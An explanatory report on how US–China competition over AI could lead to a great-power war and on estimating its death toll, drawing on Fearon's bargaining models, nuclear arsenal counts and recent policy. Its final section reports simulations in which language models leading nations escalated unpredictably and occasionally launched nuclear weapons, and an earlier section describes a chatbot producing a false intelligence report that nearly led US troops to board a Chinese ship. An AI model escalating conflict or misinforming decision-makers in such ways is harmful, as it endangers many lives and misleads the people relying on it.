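# Death tolls of a great-power war brought on by AI competition

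## What is counted and how the parts fit together

A great-power war is a war in which the armed forces of two or more of the world's strongest states fight each other directly. Competition over artificial intelligence (AI) could help start one. A state might start a preventive war, attacking because it expects to be weaker later if its rival pulls ahead. Military AI systems might also speed up a crisis until it became a war that neither government had planned. Such a war could kill anywhere from thousands to billions of people, depending heavily on whether the two sides used nuclear weapons. How many people would die in a war brought on by AI rivalry, and how many of those deaths belong in an estimate of the harm from AI?

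In the wars counted here, governments decide to fight and their forces do the fighting, though AI may be what they fight over and may help aim the weapons. An AI that acts on its own against people is a different danger. Writers on that danger usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. AGI matters to the death toll of a great-power war mainly as something states might fight over. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who examined military AI as a possible source of global catastrophe, similarly set aside the risks of future AGI and study systems that armed forces have now or could have soon. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least one million people, across several regions, within several years. A conventional war that killed 200,000 people would not meet that threshold, but it still adds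 to the expected toll.

Human extinction is also a separate outcome. In most published estimates, some people survive even a nuclear exchange, in which each side detonates nuclear weapons on the other. According to *Great power conflict*, an analysis by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and global problems, a nuclear war could kill billions of people, but the chance that it would end humanity is disputed. A statistical model of wars since 1816 by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller implies at least a 1-in-3,300 chance that any given war kills everyone. The model extrapolates to a war more than a hundred times larger than World War II, and 80,000 Hours considers the resulting risk estimate too high. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so including it in a death toll would make the total depend on how one values people who are never born.

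### Expected deaths

The basic formula has three factors:

expected deaths from AI-related war = probability of the war × deaths if it happens × share attributable to AI

The probability must be given for a stated period, since a 10% chance over ten years and a 10% chance over a century are very different risks. The death toll is an average over all possible wars, weighted by their likelihood. Expected deaths are therefore the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its death toll, summed over all outcomes.

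To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a great-power war over some period is 10%, and one such war in ten turns nuclear.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No great-power war | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| War without nuclear weapons | 9% | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| War with a nuclear exchange | 1% | 500 million | 5,000,000 |

The last column adds up to about 5 million expected deaths from great-power war of all causes. (This matches a 10% chance of war multiplied by the roughly 50 million deaths in the average war in this example.) Now suppose the chance of war would have been 8% without the competition over AI. The relative risk is the probability of an event with a given factor divided by its probability without it, which here is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25. The attributable fraction is the share of a risk that would vanish if one factor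 were absent, which here is 2 of the 10 percentage points, or 20%. About 1 million expected deaths, 20% of the 5 million, are therefore attributable to the competition over AI.

No outcome in the table has a toll close to 1 million or 5 million. Nobody dies in the most likely outcome, and the least likely one accounts for more than 99% of the expected toll. If the non-nuclear war killed ten times as many people, the expected toll would rise by less than 2%, whereas raising the probability of the nuclear outcome from 1% to 2% would almost double it. An expected toll of this kind is useful for comparing risks, but it doesn't describe any war that might occur well.

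Multiplying everything by a single share also implicitly assumes that AI makes both kinds of war more likely in the same proportion. If AI also made nuclear use more likely once fighting had begun, the share for the nuclear row would have to be above 20%. If fear of a rival's AI deterred some wars, the share could shrink or even turn negative. There are several ways to set the share, and they can give quite different answers for the same war.

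### Great powers and their arsenals

There is no standard list of great powers. Scholars of international relations often define them by military power, which depends largely on the size of the economy. 80,000 Hours uses the United States, China, Russia and India. For a war connected with AI, the main countries to consider are the United States and China, because they lead the competition, and Russia, because it has nuclear weapons, although its economy is only about a fifth the size of the American one. A longer list raises the probability of a great-power war because it includes many more pairs of states that could fight. For example, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus counts a war between any two of the ten largest military spenders.

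Two more limits on what counts as a great-power war matter when comparing forecasts. Researchers commonly require at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year to call a conflict a war, so a deadly clash between two warships might not qualify. The great powers must also fight each other directly. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has left an estimated one million people killed or wounded, but it is not a great-power war because American and Russian troops have not fought each other there.

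Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count, puts their combined total at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026.

| | Deployed | In reserve | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
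| Six other states | 412 | 613 | 1,025 | 1,105 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The military stockpile consists of deployed warheads, which are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and reserve warheads, which are in storage. Retired warheads are intact but awaiting dismantlement, so they would hardly affect the toll of a war. The six nuclear-armed states other than the United States, Russia and China are France (370 warheads in all), the United Kingdom (225), India (190), Pakistan (170), Israel (90) and North Korea (60).

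The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the same totals, but this is not an independent check, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both counts. SIPRI also reports, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), that between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The US military provides a better check on the totals. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's stockpile held approximately 4,600 warheads, compared with their own estimate of about 4,400. The gap is under 5%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a death toll.

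Warhead counts may grow and become less reliable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, ending the official declarations that analysts had relied on. Both countries could load more warheads onto missiles they already have. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, but SIPRI estimates that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

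### Targets, retaliation and the two kinds of death

How many people a given number of warheads would kill depends first on where they land. Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's nuclear and other military forces, such as missile silos, submarine ports, bomber bases and command posts. Countervalue targeting means aiming at the enemy's cities and industry. Some weapons clearly suit one purpose. Kristensen and Korda note that the United States designed the B61-13, a high-yield bomb, for hardened and large-area military targets. It finished the first production unit in 2025. The distinction between targets is much less clear, because some military targets are close to where people live. The American missile-submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, is about 20 miles from Seattle, and a strike on a port or an airfield can kill a great many people who live beside it.

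Whether a state would dare to strike first depends on its enemy's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving launchers around on land, or preparing to launch before incoming warheads arrive. Russia and the United States have had it for decades. China still keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from their missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has deployed perhaps 34. But it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, according to the US Department of Defense, and is building an early-warning system. In its 2025 assessment, the department wrote that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. China's declared policy remains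 never to use nuclear weapons first. An AI system that could track or disable a rival's nuclear forces would undermine these protections, which is one reason analysts of war pay attention to AI.

Direct deaths are those caused by blast, heat, fire and radiation in and near the places attacked. Indirect deaths come from famine, disease and the breakdown of trade and services after the attacks. Most historical datasets record battle deaths, which match neither category. 80,000 Hours gives about 17 million battle deaths for World War II and 66 million deaths in all. The difference includes civilians killed by bombing, massacres and starvation.

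Indirect deaths from a nuclear war could outnumber direct ones, because smoke from burning cities could cause famine. The soot injection is the mass of black carbon that the fires lift into the upper atmosphere, measured in teragrams (1 Tg is one million tonnes). Nuclear winter is the global cooling and loss of sunlight that this soot would cause. If it ruined harvests, people could starve even in countries that no warhead had hit.

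### The competition over AI in late 2026

American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest AI models, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek are trying to catch up. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes a November rule that also restricts Chinese companies from renting such chips in data centers abroad. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China may buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, under license, but has ordered few while it builds up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In January the US Department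 of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy for "Military AI Dominance" in which it called the transformation of warfare "a race." Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems still does mainly support work, such as predicting maintenance needs. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and by Bessent's account Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent added that this did not affect the competition, in which American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

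The risk a government would take to avoid losing the AI competition depends on what it thinks the winner gets. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, traces disagreement about this to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Laboratories already do this in part. Models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention, but they may be able to soon. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls argue that this is months away and that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others treat it as one more step in ordinary development.

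The size of the American lead in computing power depends partly on US policy. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington bargains with Beijing over access, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 to 1 by 2030. Strict enforcement of export controls doubles the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, and by 2030 it could be between 5 and 17, depending on how many chips China makes.

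## How competition over AI could give a state reason to attack

Falling behind in AI does not by itself give a government a reason to go to war. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand to roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

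Fearon imagines two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and that A and B would lose a and b by fighting, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Both then prefer any deal in which A's share is between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range is a + b wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

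Bargaining can still fail if each side knows its own strength or resolve better than the other does and has reason to hide or exaggerate it. If two players dividing $100 are both sure they would win a fight, each values fighting at $80, and no split satisfies both. Bargaining can also fail when both sides prefer a deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it, since no higher authority enforces agreements between states. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

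Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. If only one state could win an AI race, the winner could still share money, technology or influence with the loser afterward, but the loser could not rely on it to do so.

### A rival about to reach AGI

The commitment problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, which makes the whole stream worth 1,000 today. They are evenly matched now. Next year one of them will have AGI and would then win a war with probability 90%. A war would cost the other state 50. (All of these numbers are invented.)

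An even split every year would be worth 500 to the state without AGI, while attacking now would be worth 450 (half of 1,000, less 50). Both states would therefore prefer the even split to war. But the state with AGI would have no reason to stick to it. By next year, war would be worth only 50 to the state without AGI (10% of 1,000, less 50), so an offer of 5 a year would be enough to keep the peace. Even if the state with AGI gave up its entire share in the first year, the state without AGI would get 100 now and later payments worth 45 today, for a total of 145, compared with 450 from attacking now.

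Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the weight on next year's share, and c is the declining state's cost of war, in years' worth of the stakes. In the example the left side is 0.31 and the right side 0.005. (The formula holds only while war is cheap enough that the stronger state still has to offer its rival something.)

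The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it is not mistaken about anything and does not expect an invasion. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest." Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. Their fear made them more willing to risk a war, but it probably would not have caused one on its own. Fear of a rival's AGI might likewise make a government bolder in a crisis over something else.

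*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. It argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the danger in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of separately written essays. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks a state might attack to stop a rival from building AI that could neutralize its nuclear weapons or transform the balance of power. Governments had many years during the Cold War to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways of talking to each other, but Brundage warns that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

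In principle, a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. European powers once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let the others gain some too. The equivalent today would be to share AI systems or accept a limit on computing power. Such a limit is easier to check because large data centers are hard to hide. But Brundage notes that a company can run chips in another country, that inspectors would struggle to see what the chips are doing, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let countries bind themselves to commitments. However, a state would need that help before the balance of power shifted, and AGI might not exist by then.

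### Strikes on data centers

Nuclear weapons weaken the reason to attack, because a nuclear exchange could easily do more damage than everything in dispute is worth. In the example above, attacking stops being worthwhile once the declining state would lose more than 400 in a war, even though waiting leaves it with nothing after the first year.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI, mainly because they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless, such as running computers. Destroying the rival's AI program might not be feasible. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

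Rendall and colleagues add that a state might still risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems are visibly improving themselves at great speed. Laboratories already use AI to help build its successors, so governments may soon see such evidence. President Trump has already said that whoever wins AI wins.

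A government might bomb only a few data centers in the hope of avoiding a full war. The attack would have a limited aim and, if the data centers were far from cities, would kill relatively few people directly. But the conflict would stay limited only if the country under attack accepted the loss of its most important technology without escalating.

In his 2025 essay for the collection with Kreps and Brundage, Fearon questions whether AGI would shift the balance much. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, an AGI that made one country enormously rich would not let it conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers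 to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. A 90% chance of winning, as in the example, means little if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities. If AGI doesn't shift the odds, a state has no preventive motive to attack.

An AI lead might also be too short to justify a war. Brundage points out that frontier AI companies can't reliably stop state-backed hackers from stealing their systems, so other countries would not be far behind. Their main constraint would be the computing power to run the stolen systems. A government with a good chance of stealing its rival's AGI has less reason to attack.

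Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also consider war unlikely. In 2025 Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The first of the six ways is a shift in the balance of power. Even if they are right, the expected death toll could be large, because a nuclear war could kill so many people that even a low probability of one raises it substantially.

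### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and they hope that knowing this will restrain every state. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

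Sabotage could start with spying and with quiet tampering by hackers or insiders. If that failed, a state could openly use cyberattacks against a data center's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. To keep the sabotage from growing into a wider war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centers far from cities.

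The proposal addresses a gap in Fearon's model. A declining state would not need to attack now if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. It could make that commitment by credibly threatening to wreck the rival's AI project at the last moment.

The threat of sabotage is believable only if sabotage would work, and Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The saboteur must also notice the dangerous project in time. If an attack only delays the project by a few months, the saboteur has to attack again, and each attack could escalate the conflict. Mutual assured destruction works without anyone attacking, but under mutual sabotage, states might have to attack each other from time to time to show that they still can. A cyberattack on computers that the rival's armed forces also use could look like the start of a war.

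The country under attack would also try to protect itself. According to Mueller's essay in the 2025 collection, it could harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance, for instance through transparency or shared technology. The sabotage regime requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, so hardening them would undermine it. Retaliation is difficult if the victim can't tell who was responsible, and Mueller notes that many cyberattacks and acts of sabotage could remain covert. Reassurance best fits the aims of both sides, but it again depends on trust.

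Most sabotage would kill few people or none, so its contribution to the expected death toll depends almost entirely on how often it would escalate. There is no historical record from which to estimate this. States have sabotaged each other's weapons programs, but no state has tried to cripple an industry that a nuclear-armed great power considered essential to its future.

### Whether fear of catastrophe would hold states back

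In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2026) argues that, without a threat of sabotage, fear of a catastrophe caused by AGI itself cannot be relied on to restrain governments the way fear of nuclear war has discouraged first strikes. In his model, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and neither can attack the other.

Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of the project, π the probability that the AGI turns out to be safe, and D the cost to each state if it doesn't. In the simplest version the winner takes everything. A state that deploys first can expect

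πV − (1 − π)D − I.

If a state waits, its rival deploys instead, and its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether it deploys or waits, so deploying is better whenever V exceeds I/π. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, with a payoff of zero. If π is instead the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, a first strike is worthwhile only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

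The difference is large. The table takes I as 1 and π as 50%.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Prize that justifies deploying AGI | Prize that justifies a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |

A worse catastrophe makes a nuclear first strike less attractive but doesn't affect the decision to deploy AGI. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a state would deploy for any prize above 2, although it can expect a net gain only if the prize is above 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region."

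This result depends on the assumption that waiting gives no protection, because the rival will deploy anyway and its AGI will be just as dangerous. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, even a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, leaving both states safe, raises the threshold for deploying AGI from 2 to 12. If the rival were certain to hold back, the threshold would be 102, the same as in the nuclear case.

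Tan defends the assumption by saying the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states choose beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that assumed China was determined to race could cause the race it feared.

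The threshold in the table also depends on the assumption that the winner takes all the value of AGI. If the loser kept 40% of it, the threshold would rise from 2 to 10, and with an equal split neither state would have any reason to hurry. Tan therefore recommends a treaty to share the value, though this again requires the winner to keep its word. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser's most important interests, the loser would keep something even without a treaty.

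Attacking a nuclear-armed rival is still the kind of decision in the right-hand column, so the model gives no direct reason to expect war. But the same reasoning could extend to that decision. A government convinced that its rival would soon deploy a ruinous AGI would no longer see waiting as safe, and would weigh the harm of war against a disaster it expected anyway.

### AI and the survival of nuclear forces

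The restraining effect of nuclear weapons depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defense possible. Either would allow a state to strike first and escape most of the retaliation.

Fearon's 1995 model shows why an advantage to striking first would be dangerous even between states that wanted peace. If whoever strikes first in the earlier $100 example wins 90% of the time, attacking is worth $70 to each player, and no split of $100 gives both that much. In general, no peaceful deal is stable if striking first, rather than second, raises a state's probability of winning by more than the combined costs of war as a share of the prize. Fearon doubts that real states often reach this extreme. Even in July 1914, leaders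 who believed strongly in striking first did not think this alone made war inevitable. A smaller advantage still narrows the bargaining range, which makes every other cause of war more dangerous.

Fearon's 2025 essay argues that AGI is unlikely to make a reliable first strike possible. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, and could not rehearse the operation under real conditions. Thousands of steps would have to go right. If only 1,000 were essential and independent, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the operation would succeed about 37% of the time. The defender can also make this harder fairly cheaply by adding decoys, moving its forces at random and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. If AI could ever track submarines throughout the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal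 and the United States could put them in Lake Superior.

Fearon thinks perfect missile defense would be even harder. Missiles can change course in flight, and decoys give the defense many more objects to track. A state that doubted its missiles would get through could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or deliver them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop, apparently in part because of American work on missile defense.

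Fearon's argument is persuasive for countries with large and varied nuclear forces, and he limits it to them. It is harder to apply to China for now, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage. Its new silos and early-warning satellites should make its forces more secure, but AI could improve faster than a country can build submarines and silos. Fearon also concedes that the countermeasures, which include smuggled bombs, can be dangerous in themselves.

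A first-strike capability can be dangerous even if it does not work. *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2018) quotes a report saying that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing." The report added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that worked. The owner of an imperfect system may overrate it, and the other side may feel pressure to launch before losing its weapons. Fearon considers a premeditated nuclear attack unlikely for the same reasons that make its success uncertain. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

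### Not knowing who is ahead

Governments can count missiles from satellite photographs, but AI is harder to measure because the important advances are in code, data and trained models. Tests of AI systems only roughly predict what they can do in a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Both sides could therefore believe they had a good chance of winning.

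Talks could not easily settle a disagreement between rival governments over who would win a war. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan knew how much its army had improved and had better intelligence about Russia's weaknesses. Fearon explains that Russia would not have believed assurances alone, and that revealing Japan's war plan could have ruined it. A government with a powerful AI-built cyberweapon would be in a similar position, because demonstrating the weapon would show the rival what to repair.

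Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her 2025 essay that this uncertainty is the main danger and that AGI could reduce it. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other's intentions poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She considers the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, when everyone knows that something important is coming but can't tell how close a rival is. A faster and more open path to AGI would, in her view, shorten that period. AGI could then help governments simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and how the other side would interpret them. Rivals could run separate systems with common methods of testing, and even partial agreement about the likely consequences would give diplomats a basis for talks.

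Kreps assumes a moderate degree of openness, with governments able to follow each other's test results and computing power. She acknowledges that a state might prefer secrecy if it thought it could gain an edge. Fearon cautions in his essay that AGI might not be able to forecast wars well, since they are rare and depend on many hidden details, and that governments would have few ways to check its forecasts. A shared simulation that gave a wrong forecast with high confidence could mislead both sides.

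Kreps's argument is strong for wars of miscalculation but much weaker for preventive war, which in Fearon's model happens even when both sides agree exactly about their relative strength. Better information could even strengthen the motive for preventive war by confirming that a rival is about to pull ahead. Similarly, Tan expects that monitoring would calm both sides while AGI was still distant, but that a state that saw its rival close to success might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Openness would probably help most if states began it early and combined it with some way of sharing the gains.

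### Taiwan's chip factories

These pressures are most likely to combine over Taiwan. China claims the island, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Chips make Taiwan harder to bargain over because control of them affects future power. Fearon illustrates the same problem with the Soviet Union's demand in 1939 that Finland give up some tiny islands to protect Leningrad. The Finns might have preferred giving up the islands to fighting, but they feared that Stalin would use his improved position to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A deal that gave China more influence over Taiwan's chip industry could raise the same fear in Washington. However, Fearon finds that such a war requires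 rather special conditions, in which even the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in military power. Access to chips is easier to divide than an island, and the United States already adjusts it by deciding which chips China may buy.

China could not simply capture Taiwan's chip industry. The factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on other foreign suppliers, and they might not survive an invasion. An attack would make more sense as a way to deprive the United States of chips, if China thought it could manage without them better than the United States could. American export controls could strengthen that motive, because China has less to lose from the factories' destruction if it can't buy their best chips. China's progress in making its own chips would have the same effect, but it would also reduce China's need for Taiwan's factories and its fear of falling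 behind permanently.

AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack. He expects such systems to favor the defender once both sides have them, because an invading force has to expose itself as it advances. Cyberattacks might also make both governments less confident that an operation as complicated as a landing on Taiwan would work.

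If chips make Taiwan more valuable to both the United States and China, Fearon's auction model implies that each would accept more risk of nuclear war before backing down. The chip industry could therefore make a Taiwan war deadlier even if neither government started it over chips.

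## How military use of AI could turn a crisis into a war

A government starts a preventive war when it decides that fighting now is better than waiting. Two governments can also end up in a war that neither planned, because leaders misread a crisis or fighting spreads faster than they can stop it. Military AI could make this more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide, giving them false information, or advising them to escalate.

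AI could help turn a crisis into a war without controlling weapons or having aims of its own. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present-day systems could bring about a nuclear war by worsening the blind spots in human judgment, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information during a crisis. A president would still give the order to launch, but software would have shaped what the president believed was happening.

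### Less time to decide

Armed forces want AI largely because it is fast. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which summarizes CNN reporting, American officials hope AI will speed up decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move. They also fear falling behind China.

Faster military AI can give one side an advantage over the other, but it can also leave both worse off. If each side's software can find the other's ships and missile launchers and plan a strike on them within minutes, a commander who spends an hour checking a suspicious report may lose those forces in that time. Both sides then have reason to act on weaker evidence or let software respond automatically, which gives each more to fear from the other. A collision at sea could lead to several rounds of attack and retaliation before the two governments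 had spoken.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the value of having time to deliberate. On the first day, President Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned toward bombing the Soviet missiles. After more discussion, they chose a blockade instead. The recordings of their meetings run to 43 hours (Payne, *AI Arms and Influence*, 2026).

People also need time to check nuclear warnings, because warning systems produce false alarms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems from 1977 to 1984, or nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. If they had a 1-in-10,000 chance of mistaking an alarm for a real attack, the chance of at least one mistake over the eight years would have been about 11%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1%. (Both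 error rates are invented, and the staff would still have had to convince senior officers and the president that the attack was real.) Having less time to check would raise the error rate, while better software could lower it or reduce the number of alarms.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the 2026 American war with Iran as the first in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets. In late February a missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its computer systems did not exchange data. AI did not obviously cause this failure, and the military hopes AI will close such gaps. But when a force strikes thousands of targets, people have less time to notice an error in any one of them. If Chinese or Russian advisers had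 been in the building, the same mistake would have killed citizens of a rival great power.

### False and forged information

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Jerusalem Post, two of CNN's sources said armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air.

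The report was false because an analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo. The Jerusalem Post reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command found, before the boarding, that AI had generated the report. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an analyst at the same command used the chatbot to produce it. The two accounts may describe the same person, who would have checked the work after others had begun to act on it.

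The details of the operation come from CNN's four unnamed sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One of the four said that the report "almost started a war." That is probably an exaggeration, because a war would have required American troops to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep fighting rather than settle.

Earlier American mistakes involving China stopped well short of that. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, but inspectors then found no such chemicals on board. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and Washington blamed a targeting error. Both incidents caused lasting anger in China, but neither led to fighting. A boarding in 2026 might have gone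 worse, since China's navy is far stronger now and American forces were already at war nearby.

Intelligence errors happened long before chatbots, as the Yinhe case shows. A chatbot can make them easier to make and harder to spot, because it writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Officers further up the chain who read the finished report may not know how little evidence supports it. The number of people who could make such a mistake is also growing. The strategy that the Department of War issued in January aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian personnel, at every classification level. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

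The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the nuclear command system, and in the ordinary sensors and intelligence that supply it with information, could give leaders false confidence in what they see. A government could therefore keep AI out of the launch system and still have a president make a nuclear decision based on AI errors.

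AI could also be used to deceive leaders deliberately. A rival, a terrorist group or an ally hoping for help could fake a video of an attack or a recording of a general's orders. Kempkey and colleagues warn that disinformation made with AI could disrupt the communication that governments rely on to calm a crisis. Leaders might believe a fake or dismiss a genuine message as fake. Great powers can check a video against satellite images and intercepted communications, so a forged video alone is unlikely to start a war. It would be most dangerous if it confirmed what leaders already feared and they had only minutes to respond.

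### Language models in simulated crises

Advice from AI could also push a government toward war. Researchers have tested this by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of countries in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model led eight invented nations for 14 turns, each representing one day. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The games began either peacefully or after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even in games that began peacefully. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4, are now long out of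 date.

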